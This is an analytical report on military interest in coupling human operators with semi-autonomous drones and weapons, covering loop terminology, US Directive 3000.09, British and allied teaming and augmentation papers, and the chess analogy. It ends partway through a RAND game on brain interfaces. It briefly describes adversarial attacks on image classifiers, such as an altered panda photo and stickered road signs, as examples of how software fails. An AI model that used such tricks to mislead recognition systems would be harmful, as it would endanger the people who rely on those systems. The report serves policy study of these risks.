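# Why militaries want closer links between human operators and semi-autonomous vehicles and weapons

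## What closer coupling means and which systems it concerns

Human-machine coupling is how often, how quickly and how directly a person and a machine exchange information and commands during a task. In military use, the machine is a drone, a ground robot, an uncrewed boat or a guided weapon that can do part of its work without a person steering it. Armed forces have had such machines for decades, but the war in Ukraine has made them common. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write in *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that drones account for roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides.

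These machines still need a lot of people. According to the same paper, hitting one target with one first-person-view drone (a small aircraft whose pilot sees through its camera) takes three to six people: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to strike. Most of the aircraft also depend on an unbroken data link (the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries the picture to the operator and commands back). If jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most of them crash or drift off course.

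Planners can address this by improving the connection between person and machine or by building machines that need it less. Defence thinkers disagree about which to do and for which tasks, partly because they use the word "close" loosely.

### Four measures of coupling

Coupling has at least four parts, which can vary independently. The first is how often the operator acts, which may be many times a second, every few minutes, or only once. The second is the delay between a command and its effect. The third is the directness of the interface, meaning how much translation lies between what the operator wants and what the machine does. A control stick is more direct than a typed order, and a device that reads brain signals would in principle be more direct than either. The fourth is the stage of the mission at which the person decides, which may be during planning, when choosing a target, or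 in the final second before impact.

Suppose a crew has a small drone with a camera and a warhead, and can use it in four ways.

The crew can fly the aircraft by hand through remote control. The aircraft then does only what the pilot commands, and a bad link immediately makes it fly badly.

The crew can instead set waypoints on a map, and the autopilot keeps the aircraft level and on course. In this arrangement, which engineers call supervisory control, the person sets goals and watches while the machine makes the fast corrections. When the aircraft arrives, the operator looks at the video, picks a target and takes over for the attack.

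In the third use, the operator marks a target on the screen and the drone finishes the attack alone. Software tracks the marked object and guides the aircraft into it, even if the link fails on the way down.

Finally, the crew can give the drone an area, a time limit and a description of what to look for, and let it search. The drone then finds, selects and strikes a target without a person approving the strike. This is the kind of autonomy that matters most in the policy debate.

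| How the crew uses the drone | How often the operator acts | Delay before a command takes effect | Interface | When the person decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flies it by hand | Continuously | A fraction of a second, and all of it hurts | Sticks and live video | Up to the moment of impact |
| Steers it by waypoints | Every few minutes | A few seconds do no harm in transit | Points on a map | On arrival, when picking the target |
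| Lets it finish an attack on a chosen target | Once, to mark the target | Matters until the software has the target, then hardly at all | A mark on the video | Shortly before impact |
| Sends it to search an area alone | Before launch | As long as the flight itself | A mission plan | Before the drone has found anything |

Going from hand flying to waypoints greatly reduces the operator's workload but barely changes the decision to strike. Going from a marked target to an area search removes only one more action, the marking, but it changes what the operator decides. The operator now approves a kind of target in a place, without having seen the particular truck that the drone hits. A slow link does not hinder a searching drone's attack, because the drone does not use the link to attack. But as the delay column shows, this case has the longest gap of the four between the human decision and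 its result, and a good deal can change on the ground in an hour.

Most fielded systems sit in the first three rows. Navigation assistance and automatic target recognition are already routine in Ukraine, according to CSIS, while nobody has fielded a drone that can take a goal and work out everything else, Russia's V2U being the closest. (Later in the same paper Bondar and Mande write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", so even specialists use the top category loosely.)

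### In, on and out of the loop

Three popular terms describe how much control a person has over a weapon. A person is *in the loop* if the weapon needs their approval for each engagement, *on the loop* if they can watch and stop it, and *out of the loop* if they can do neither once the weapon is active. The crew flying by hand or by waypoints is in the loop. So is the operator who marks a target, at least when choosing it, though perhaps nobody can call off the attack in its last few seconds. In the area search, the operator is on the loop if the drone keeps a working link and an abort command, and out of the loop otherwise. Jamming the link in mid-flight could therefore move the operator from on the loop to out of it.

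Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College, objects that the scheme misleads when people apply it to the use of weapons, because a human is always in the loop somewhere. He quotes Joseph Chapa, formerly the US Air Force's chief responsible AI ethics officer, who says that whether a human is in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop." If the loop starts when the drone leaves its launcher, the area search has no human in it, but if it starts in the planning room, it includes the officer who drew the search box. Deveraux is right that the phrase is meaningless without a starting point. But if the loop includes whoever designed and tasked the weapon, every weapon ever made has a human in the loop, and the phrase no longer distinguishes an attack on a marked target from an area search.

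Official statements also contain this ambiguity. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a US defence official as saying that under Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already explained that the original 2012 directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, and the 2023 revision did not add that requirement. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The official's statement is true only if being "in the loop" includes human decisions made well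 before launch.

### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

The directive matters because its categories determine which weapons need special permission and much of the English-language debate uses its terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, so there is no rival standard to use instead.

The 2023 text appears to be still in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the Secretary of War (the current title of the defence secretary) 90 days to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on September 3, but no replacement seems to have become public by early December 2026, and observers still dispute how far a rewrite should go. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the policy an inadequate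 answer to the risks, found that the 2023 revision did not radically change the 2012 version.

Three definitions carry the policy.

A **semi-autonomous weapon** is one that, once activated, is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may also find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in on the target, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage.

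An **autonomous weapon**, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon** is an autonomous weapon designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. It is a type of autonomous weapon, not a category between semi-autonomous and autonomous. Deveraux finds the three definitions easy to translate into loop terms, with a human in the loop for semi-autonomous weapons, on the loop for operator-supervised ones, and out of the loop for autonomous ones.

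The Department of Defense uses "specific target group" to mean a discrete set of things, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla, rather than a type of target, such as a model of tank. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous if the crew sends it against the column of tanks on the north road, but autonomous if the crew sends it against any tank of that model in the valley, even though the airframe, the software and the effect on the target may be identical.

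The marked-target attack clearly uses a semi-autonomous weapon, and the area search clearly uses an autonomous one, which is operator-supervised if the crew can abort. Hand flying is harder to classify. Human Rights Watch counts remotely operated armed drones as semi-autonomous, and the directive covers armed platforms that people fly remotely. But the directive exempts munitions that the operator guides manually, such as laser-guided and wire-guided weapons. It therefore covers a drone that drops a bomb and flies home, but a pilot who steers the drone itself into a truck is arguably using a manually guided munition, which would put one of the most common weapons of the Ukraine war outside the directive. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't apply to the same aircraft carrying only a camera, however independently it flies.

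The label determines whether a weapon needs senior review. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three again before fielding, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives the review for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously. A drone that offered all four uses would therefore need the review because of the fourth, even if its crews never selected it. Operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, ships, vehicles and deployed drones against incoming attacks are also exempt, provided they engage equipment and not people. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*, describes a debate in which no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Rules that depend on intended use and on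 the difference between a column and a model of tank probably contribute to that disagreement.

The definitions classify a weapon by who selects its target, not by how closely it is coupled to an operator. A homing missile that nobody can contact after launch counts as semi-autonomous if an operator chose its target and the firing procedures make it likely that the seeker will detect only that target when it switches on. A ship's defensive gun that selects its own targets counts as autonomous even when a sailor watches its display constantly and is ready to stop it. The missile therefore falls into the category with more human control, although its connection to the operator is looser. The directive does require an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It sets no figure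 for delay and no minimum for how often an operator must act. For the area search, the closest it comes to requiring a link with the operator is the rule that a weapon must complete its engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise break off or request more input.

Other governments use different terms. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, contrasts the British standard of "appropriate human oversight" with the "meaningful human control" that 42 states endorsed in September 2025.

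### The decision cycle and the idea of tempo

Much of the military interest in coupling comes from a model of combat that John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, developed from the 1970s onward. Boyd described fighting as a repeated cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. Observing means taking in information, and orienting means making sense of it in the light of training, experience and expectation. The act changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. (Writers often confuse this cycle with the loop in "human in the loop", which is a different concept.) A side that goes through the cycle faster than its opponent forces the opponent to react to a situation that no longer exists. Planners call the relative rate *tempo*.

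Boyd made an argument about coupling before the term was in use. One of his examples was the air war over Korea, where American F-86 pilots had a better view from the cockpit than their opponents in MiG-15s, and powered controls that let them switch manoeuvres more quickly.

When the drone is under manual control, the pilot takes part in all four steps, and the link adds its delay twice per cycle, once when the image comes back and once when the command goes out. With waypoints, the machine does most of the routine acting. With a marked target, it runs the whole cycle during the last part of the flight, but only for one object that a person has already identified. In the area search, it also does the orienting, such as determining whether a shape under the trees is a tank or a tractor. Boyd thought orientation was the most important step because an error there undermines every later step.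 People who discuss tempo tend to overlook that a force that goes through the cycle quickly but misunderstands the situation makes its mistakes sooner.

In the model, a force can gain time either by speeding up the exchange between person and machine or by removing it, but the model does not establish which is better. CSIS leans toward removing it, arguing that human operators cannot handle the volume of data or the pace of decisions that future uncrewed warfare will demand. Bondar and Mande give no measurement to support this claim, which may well hold for a missile barrage but not for a six-hour watch over a road.

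### Two senses of "tighter"

People who call for a tighter link between humans and machines may want a better connection, with less delay, a clearer picture and a more natural way to give commands. They may instead want humans to have more authority over each act, so that the machine does less without permission.

An operator can have a good connection to a weapon without having much authority over it, and the reverse is also possible. If the searching drone has an excellent video link but no abort command, its operator can watch a strike but cannot prevent it. An officer with only a slow, crackling radio link to a drone still has complete authority over its fire if it cannot shoot until he approves each shot by voice. A better connection may even come with less authority, if the commander uses the time it saves to give the operator five more drones and a few seconds for each.

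This confusion lets people agree in public while wanting opposite things. An engineer who promises to bring the operator "closer to the machine" may mean a faster display, while a legislator who hears the promise may think of a veto. Of the four measures, the first sense concerns the delay and the interface, and the second mainly concerns the stage at which the person decides. Both involve how often the operator acts, which is probably why they are easy to confuse.

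There are four positions in the field. Advocates of human-machine teaming want people and partly autonomous machines to work as one unit, in steady contact, with each doing what it does best. Advocates of more direct interfaces think screens and control sticks waste the operator's time and attention. They want faster channels, which for some include brain-computer interfaces. Advocates of deciding before launch, including Deveraux, think human judgment belongs mainly in choosing the mission, targets and limits, and that the weapon should then be free to work without a link. Advocates of human control, who cite law and responsibility, want binding rules to ensure that a person understands, directs and can limit each use of force, however much this slows the use of force.

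## The official case for teams of people and machines

The fullest official argument for teaming is *Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18, 2018), from the UK Ministry of Defence's in-house think tank, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre. It covers the years to 2035 and is meant to guide the development of forces and help frame policy. The ministry lists it online as "Guidance", but it does not commit anyone to buying drones or keeping a person at the controls. Later British papers build on it but are less explicit in their reasoning.

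### From mass to teams

Military planners argue that cheap robotic systems provide mass, meaning more sensors and weapons in more places without more soldiers. These systems also extend a force's reach and persistence, since a drone can stay over a road long after a pilot on board would have had to land. Software that sorts information quickly helps a commander understand a situation and act on it first. The UK Ministry of Defence adds that an automated system lacks initiative when the enemy does something unexpected, but it also does not freeze in shock.

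The ministry compares robotic systems to the aircraft that overtook the battleship. Between the world wars, navies almost tripled the battleship's displacement, doubled the range of its main guns and raised its speed by half, but it remained the same kind of ship. Aircraft in 1914 were slow, lightly armed and useful mainly for scouting and directing the guns. By 1941, after a fairly modest investment, they dominated naval war. The ministry expects robotic systems to develop in a similar way, first augmenting existing forces, then working in parallel with them, and finally replacing some of them. The example explains why the ministry wants to invest early, but one success doesn't show that drones will repeat it, and planners in 1920 could have invested in many other inventions.

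More machines produce more data. When the note came out, a single sortie by an MQ-9 Reaper, a large surveillance and strike drone, produced between 20 and 40 laptops' worth. Headquarters had replaced paper with screens and gained information, but had become harder to move and reorganise. The ministry concludes that people cannot process the data a larger fleet would send back, so software has to filter and combine it before anyone looks at it.

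People are still needed because of the way narrow AI, which is software optimised for particular tasks, fails. According to the ministry, automated systems have harder limits than people and cope badly with situations outside their design. A tired analyst gets slower and sloppier, while software at the edge of its competence may be completely wrong with full confidence. The note cites an experiment in which researchers imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda. The software had labelled the original a panda with 57.7 percent confidence, but it labelled the altered version a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. Other experimenters put stickers on road signs and made self-driving car software mistake them for different signs, and in war an enemy will be trying to cause such mistakes.

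Automated systems can also fail together. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading programs reacted to one another and briefly cut trillions of dollars from the value of the US stock market in under 36 minutes. The ministry expects fast military systems to interact in ways that nobody intended, and wants a person to watch for such interactions.

The ministry then divides work between people and machines by how clearly a task is defined. A machine will probably do well where the rules, the measures of success and the features to recognise are clear. The ministry considers the mental effort a task takes a poor guide to how hard it is to automate, though many people assume otherwise. By its test, software can take over much of accountancy and insurance, but waiting at tables is hard to automate. In combat, the ministry would use software for sorting, counting and flying, and leave people the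 work that depends on context. For example, a soldier assaulting a building has to open doors, shift rubble and decide whether the figure with a gun is a combatant or a child who has picked one up. Since neither people nor machines are good at everything, the ministry concludes that the advantage will go to the force with the most effective teams, which may not be the one with the newest algorithm.

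Because software can fail abruptly, a team is better than a person or machine alone only if the person can take over at short notice. The ministry admits that the machine may hand the problem to someone who was not paying attention and has no time to understand it. It points to airline pilots to show that people remain essential when an autopilot can no longer handle the situation, but it also cites the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 as a textbook case of faded skills and a crew that misunderstood its situation.

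The division of labour is also dated. The ministry limited the note to the era of narrow AI and wrote that its assumptions would stop being valid as general AI, which could do everything a human brain can, came near. In 2018 it listed images and sound among the things that software understood poorly, though it conceded that machines were already overtaking people at recognising images. Today's general-purpose models handle pictures, speech and text together, and fit neither of the note's two categories well. This weakens any fixed list of what only people can do, but has less effect on the ministry's other reason for keeping people, that assessing risk should remain a human responsibility.

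### Variable autonomy and the data link

The ministry's solution is variable autonomy, which lets operators raise or lower how much a machine does alone as circumstances change. Someone flying one drone through difficult terrain has no attention left for the others or for thinking about the battle. Operators should therefore be able to leave most of their machines on routine, low-risk tasks and attend to whatever is important or ambiguous. Automatic alerts have to call them back to those machines early enough to get their bearings, decide and act.

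The UK Ministry of Defence describes this as mission command for an age of AI. In mission command, a commander sets an aim and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. A sensible commander gives an experienced lieutenant more freedom than a new one, and gives both less when a mistake would be serious. The operator would do the same with machines, acting rarely for most of a mission and very often in a crisis.

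Control would also pass between people. The ministry wants operators to share a pool of machines instead of each being permanently tied to one drone, so that whoever understands the situation best can take over the most suitable machine and release the rest. Pre-set limits would stop people from taking over more than they can handle. For example, a watchkeeper in an operations room should not be able to take over flying a complex aircraft, but could, with permission, briefly turn its camera to show the pilot a target.

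The same design is also supposed to reduce reliance on the data link. Remote control uses radio spectrum, which is crowded and which an enemy will jam. A machine that can do more on its own needs less bandwidth (the amount of data a link can carry) and is harder to disrupt. The note contains a sample order: go to this grid square, watch this area, report enemy units and otherwise stay silent, apart from a report on the machine's own condition every three days. The replies can be just as short. A message that four tanks are moving north uses a tiny fraction of the bandwidth that live video of them would.

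This is a good argument about the average load on the link, but variable autonomy depends on the peak load. The operator wants live video and direct control when the situation has become confusing, which is also when a capable enemy's jamming is likely to be worst. If the link is down, the machine cannot give control back, so someone must decide before launch whether it will carry on, circle or go home, even though the designers meant human control to be adjustable throughout. A larger fleet that watches more places also collects more data, some of which must be transmitted. How much bandwidth a force saves depends on how much sorting the machines do on board and how far commanders trust the result. The ministry itself says that people will demand less connectivity as they come to trust the AI more.

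Alerts have a related weakness. The ministry distinguishes software that detects when it is reaching its limits from software that fails without detecting this, and only the first kind can alert an operator. The panda experiment produced the second kind of failure. The software's confidence rose, so an alarm triggered by low confidence would not have gone off.

Six years later, the centre was still working on how such teams make decisions. It released *Decision-making* (Walker and Smeddle, 2024), an unedited information note on that question, to support a project on future command and control.

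### Cost, casualties, recruits and rivals

Planners also have plainer motives, and they discuss cost most openly. In March 2017 General David Perkins of the US Army said that an ally had fired a $3 million Patriot missile at a quadcopter that cost $200 on Amazon. "I'm not sure that's a good economic exchange ratio," he joked. The UK Ministry of Defence, which tells the story, expects large numbers of cheap systems to overwhelm expensive defences. The UK Government's *Strategic Defence Review 2025* also expects autonomy to bring greater accuracy and "cheaper capabilities".

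The price of the aircraft is only part of the cost, because even a small strike drone needs several people, as CSIS found in Ukraine. The ministry warns that cheap equipment also needs frequent replacement, which requires much faster procurement and logistics. It rejects automating whatever is easy and leaving people to do the rest, because this produces systems that are cheap but neither resilient nor effective. Its case for teaming therefore gives little support to saving money on people.

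The British Army's 2022 *Approach to Robotics and Autonomous Systems* says that "metal before flesh" will become the norm as robots take over more dull, dirty and dangerous work and commanders treat some of them as sacrificial. The Ministry of Defence made the same point about casualties in 2018, when it wrote that cheap machines could absorb losses on a scale that no one would want an all-human force to suffer.

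Sending only machines risks fewer lives, but the ministry also saw a drawback. Allies, enemies and voters are unlikely to see this as a commitment comparable to "boots on the ground". The ministry's example is a US underwater drone that the Chinese navy pulled out of the sea and returned five days later. The ministry thought China would probably have treated a crewed warship differently, partly because the legal status of such drones was uncertain.

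Officially, the UK intends machines to add to its soldiers rather than replace them. The 2025 Strategic Defence Review says there is "no scope for reducing" the number of regulars, even with much more autonomy, and calls for slightly more soldiers when funding allows. A shortage of soldiers could still be a motive. According to the House of Lords Library (2026), the full-time trained strength of the UK forces fell 6 percent, from 134,530 in January 2023 to 126,440 in January 2026. The British Army's vision for 2035 also includes fewer soldiers in a given area and more small, cheap platforms.

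Recruitment has also improved a little. In 2025, 14,340 people joined the regular forces, 12 percent more than the year before, and 13,500 left. If the forces shrink again, drones will not help unless automation reduces the crew each one needs.

The last motive is rivalry. The ministry's foreword to the 2018 note says, "We are in a race with our adversaries," and the note lists the United States, China and Russia as countries that have declared strategies for gaining an advantage through robotics and AI. The ministry also quotes Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and concludes that pursuing AI is "non-negotiable".

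Competition with rivals is a reason to hurry, but not a reason to build teams of people and machines. If a rival gained speed by removing the human operator, a planner who cared only about the competition would have to do the same, unless there were separate evidence that a team performs better than a machine alone.

### From the Third Offset to the British force mix

The United States took up the idea before Britain did. In November 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced a search for a third "offset", a way to make up for an opponent's strengths with technology. The first offset had been nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and the second had been precision weapons and stealth from the 1970s. Robert Work, Hagel's deputy, led the effort and centred it on combining people and machines. He listed five parts: machines that learn, software that helps people decide, devices that help soldiers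 do their jobs, crewed vehicles working with uncrewed ones, and weapons that share a network. In December 2015 he said it would be shameful if, ten years later, the first one through a breach was not a robot. The British planners of 2018 were more cautious on this point and kept the assault on a building as a job for people.

The UK Ministry of Defence claimed in a footnote that the core of the American Third Offset mirrored older Russian and Chinese programmes. If so, each side can describe its own programme as a response to the other's.

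A 2021 British paper on human augmentation looked at changing the person, which leads towards more direct interfaces, while the British Army set dates for teaming soldiers with machines. The Army wanted one light brigade with robotic systems by 2025, brigades built around them by 2030, and robots at every level of a division by 2035. It expects teams to develop in three stages. In "enhanced" teams, machines are tools that soldiers control, which takes considerable attention. In "integrated" teams, soldiers give machines tasks. In "supervised" teams, machines outperform people and need only supervision.

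In the Army's three stages, control mostly moves from the soldier to the machine as technology and trust grow, rather than rising and falling with the situation as it does under the variable autonomy of the 2018 note. The Army adds that the level of autonomy will depend on the environment, the mission and the distance from human control. It also promises that commanders will remain wholly accountable and that there will always be a "safety catch". But supervising a machine that performs better than any person is harder than using a tool, because it is less obvious when to intervene.

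The Army draws a lesson about organisation from the history of the tank. The British fielded tanks in 1916 to support the infantry in the kind of battle they were already fighting. By 1939 the Germans had built a new way of fighting around tanks, and they did much better. The Army infers that robots alone will transform nothing, which is close to the ministry's claim that the best team beats the best algorithm. By 2024 the subject had its own literature, including *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), published jointly by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, and the American Special Competitive Studies Project.

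According to the UK Government's 2025 defence review, the Army is likely to need a "20-40-40" mix. Crewed platforms would make up 20 percent and would control another 40 percent that are reusable, such as drones that survive repeated missions. The remaining 40 percent would be consumables: rockets, shells, missiles and one-way attack drones.

The ratio appears in the review's discussion of land forces but not in its formal recommendations for the Army, so the government did not adopt it when it accepted all 62 recommendations. Politicians and journalists still quote it as if it were a plan. The review has no equivalent ratio for the air force, a gap that RUSI's *The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action* also points out.

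The reviewers also did not explain what the percentages measure. They are not shares of the budget. *UK Chief of General Staff pitches British Army Growth through Transformation* (Fiorenza, 2025) reports that General Roly Walker, the head of the Army, wanted half of spending to go to the crewed 20 percent and half to everything else. The percentages cannot be counts of objects either, because the Army would then have only two drones and two shells for each tank. Walker's split would also make the average crewed vehicle only four times as expensive as the average uncrewed or expendable item, when a tank costs thousands of times as much as a small drone. The ratio probably describes something like shares of combat power. That makes it a reasonable slogan for the direction the Army should take, but nobody could use it to check whether the Army has met the goal. RUSI's writer has the same complaint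 about the promise to make the Army ten times more lethal.

Spending gives a better idea of the priorities. The UK Government's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026) assigns over £5 billion to autonomous systems over four years, roughly 2 percent of the £298 billion total. It also assigns over £20 billion to the Army's lethality, a sum that partly overlaps with the first and covers armoured vehicles as well as drones, missiles and AI. Janes (2026) quotes a ministry official telling reporters "We're spending like crazy" about three crewed vehicles, the Boxer, Ajax and Challenger 3. Small drones are cheap, so a small share of the budget can still buy many of them. General Sir Richard Barrons, one of the three leaders of the review, still praised the 20-40-40 structure a year later in Forces News' *Strategic Defence Review hailed as transformative*, which also reported problems in carrying it out.

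In the air, the reviewers would keep a crewed aircraft at the heart of the system only until AI and autonomy reach "the necessary levels of capability and trust".

### Australian, NATO and Chinese papers

The Australian Army's *Robotic and Autonomous Systems Strategy* of 2018 is the document that most resembles the British note. It aims to lighten soldiers' physical and mental loads, improve decisions, generate mass through human-machine teaming, protect the force and make it more efficient. Australia has an especially clear reason to want mass because it has a small army and a very large area to defend.

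NATO's artificial intelligence strategy, which the allies agreed in October 2021, focuses more on how they should use AI than on how it could help them win. Its six principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. Governability is the most relevant to linking operators with machines. It calls for appropriate interaction between the two, and for the ability to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Because the allies buy most of their own weapons, NATO mainly contributes a common standard.

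In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government wrote that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon and that its forces still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries and risked technological surprise. In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, it proposed to ban only "unacceptable" systems, which, among other features, cannot be stopped once they have started. "Acceptable" systems could be highly autonomous as long as they stayed under human control and a person could suspend them at any time. On its face, the requirement that a person can always suspend the weapon is stricter than the US directive, which allows autonomous weapons that nobody can call back. But the proposed ban is narrow, and many weapons would fit neither group, such as a drone that loses its link while searching and shuts itself down after an hour.

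| Paper | Problem named | Remedy | Role left to the person | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2018 | Too much data for people; AI that fails abruptly | Variable autonomy | Judging context and risk | Concept paper |
| British Army, 2022 | Rivals with cheap, capable technology | Robots throughout a division by 2035 | Supervising and answering for machines | Army plan, marked as a draft |
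| UK Government, 2025 | War in Europe; "hollowed out" forces | Crewed, reusable and expendable systems together | Controlling uncrewed systems | Government policy, except for the 20-40-40 ratio |
| Australian Army, 2018 | Overloaded soldiers; lack of mass | Human-machine teaming | Making decisions with machine support | Service strategy |
| NATO, 2021 | Rivals' use of AI; need for common standards | Six shared principles | Overseeing and switching off | Political commitment |
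| China, 2019 and 2022 | Technological lag behind leading forces | "Intelligent" forces; a narrow ban | Suspending the weapon | White paper; negotiating proposal |

Directive 3000.09 is more binding on US officials who want to develop autonomous weapons than any of these papers is on anyone. The papers all call for a person to be involved, but that person may steer the machine, supervise it or only be able to switch it off.

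### The chess tournament of 2005

The UK Ministry of Defence's main evidence that a team beats a machine comes from chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, the world champion, and many people concluded that human players had nothing more to offer. In 2005 a tournament allowed any combination of people and computers to enter. Two American amateurs with three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters with computers and entrants with more computing power. Kasparov, whom the ministry quotes at length, credited the amateurs' skill at directing their computers to look deeply into particular positions. In his summary, a weak human with a machine and a better process beat a strong computer playing alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. Robert Work had also used chess played by people and computers together to explain the Third Offset in 2015.

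The result supports the claim about process, though it comes from a single tournament. It is no longer good evidence that people will keep improving the machine's play. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, in a match. Engines kept improving until one on a phone could beat any grandmaster, and human partners came to contribute almost nothing. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, nearly all top-level games now end in draws, so even experts with time to think can rarely add enough to win.

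The 2018 note contains a hint of this in a footnote, where the ministry mentions AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess at the highest level in four hours by playing only against itself. It had no human partner.

Some simple arithmetic shows why a good partner can become a bad one without changing at all. Suppose that software picks the wrong move 20 times in 100. Its partner corrects half of those mistakes and wrongly overrules one in twenty of the good moves. The team gains ten moves and loses four. Now suppose the software improves until it is wrong only once in 100. The same partner corrects half a mistake on average and spoils about five good moves, so the team plays worse than the software alone. In general, a person who can overrule the machine improves its choices only if

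*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*),

where *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *f* is the share of its correct choices that the person overturns. As *e* falls, *f* has to fall with it. Beyond some point the best process is to leave the machine alone. (The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is fair enough for an illustration from chess but not for weapons, where a person who prevents one terrible error may be worth many small delays.)

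Planners can reply, following the ministry's own rule of thumb, that war is much less codified than chess. Chess has fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning, and both players can see the whole board. AlphaZero could learn by playing itself because every practice game had the same rules as a real one. A machine can't practise war this way, because the enemy hides, invents new tactics and tampers with sensor data, civilians are present, and the political aim may change halfway through. The ministry expects people to understand context better than machines for a long time, and thinks that even an imperfect human response to a new situation is likely to be more useful than the machine's. Nobody knows *e* for a future war either, so a commander cannot tell when the machine has become good enough to operate alone.

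The reply is convincing for decisions like the one about the child with the gun, but much weaker for the parts of war that resemble a game. The ministry expects machines to dominate simple areas of the battlefield that contain only combatants, and describes cyber operations as codified by nature. It also reports that software was already beating US fighter pilots in simulated air combat, using no more processing power than a $35 computer has. Shooting down a missile over open sea is like chess in many of these respects, while guarding a village checkpoint is like it in hardly any, so the same force may need machines that act alone for missile defense and close teams of people and machines for the checkpoint.

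## The case for more direct interfaces, including brain interfaces

Under variable autonomy, an operator has to take over a machine at short notice, work out what is happening and then return control to it, using a screen and a set of controls. Some planners think this equipment will limit teams of people and machines however capable the machines become, so they want to improve the connection between operator and machine. Their ideas include better displays, sensors that detect when an operator is overloaded, and brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain or send signals to it.

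### The British-German paper of 2021

The fullest official statement of this view is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021). The ministry's in-house think tank wrote it with its German counterpart, the Bundeswehr Office for Defence Planning. The two offices define human augmentation as the use of science and technology to improve human performance, temporarily or permanently. This definition covers sleep schedules and binoculars as well as brain implants.

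The planners see people as central to war but also as its "weakest link". Three pressures are adding to this weakness. Sensors supply more data than anyone can process. War has become more complex, because a small event on one street can have strategic consequences almost at once. War has also become faster. Cyber operations already run at the speed of signals in fibre-optic cable, and the planners expect missiles that fly near the Earth at a mile per second.

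The planners, as in the 2018 note on teaming, want to keep people in war to deal with unforeseen events. They cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who overrode a false missile warning in 1983. They expect uncrewed systems to multiply what one soldier can do, but only if the interfaces between people and machines become much better. They call augmentation the missing part of the puzzle because earlier work on human-machine teaming had focused mostly on the machine.

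A better interface could shorten the time between a decision and a command, and a well-designed display could make data easier to take in. Operators would still have to judge for themselves what an ambiguous event means.

According to a disclaimer on its first page, the paper represents only the view of the two planning offices. It is not British or German policy. The UK Ministry of Defence lists it online as guidance intended as a foundation for more detailed research.

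The planners reached their conclusions by imagining the year 2050. In workshops, they identified 35 factors, such as cost, ethics and military needs, and reduced them to 14. They then described four to six ways each factor might develop, and used software to remove contradictory combinations and group the rest. They developed seven scenarios and analysed the opportunities and threats in the four of most military interest. In one, a modified virus kills billions and people can survive infection only through augmentation. In another, the West bans invasive augmentation because of its side effects while the East keeps it.

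This method checks whether a set of assumptions is consistent, but not whether the assumptions are likely. Augmentation also works in all four scenarios that the planners analysed, even where it is unsafe or too expensive for most people. The exercise therefore couldn't show what armed forces should do if brain interfaces never work well enough to use.

The planners were more careful when they rated particular technologies. They put brain interfaces and genetic engineering among the most transformative, but also among the least mature and the hardest to make policy for. Two-way interfaces had achieved only limited results in narrow laboratory conditions. The planners advised watching them closely and being ready to act. They thought interfaces that didn't require surgery offered the best balance between performance and ethical acceptability. For quick gains at low cost, they recommended better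 sleep, nutrition and monitoring.

### RAND's game

Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels (2020), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, used a one-day game to explore whether soldiers would want a brain interface if they could have one. They ran the game with RAND, an American research organisation, in July 2018 for a small group of players. Some players knew neuroscience, military technology or human-machine teaming. The others were serving or former officers and experts on military affairs, many with experience of urban operations.

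The players received a "toolbox" of seven imagined capabilities:

- help with decisions, by passing data between a brain and a computer
- direct control of drones, robots and other machines
- silent communication between people
- monitoring of fatigue, stress and attention
- better concentration and control of emotions
- greater strength and sharper senses
- faster training

Some passages of the study list six tools because mental and physical improvements are combined. Each player had three poker chips for each tool and could place one or two tools on each of six military functions, such as intelligence or supply, or leave a function blank and rely on ordinary methods.

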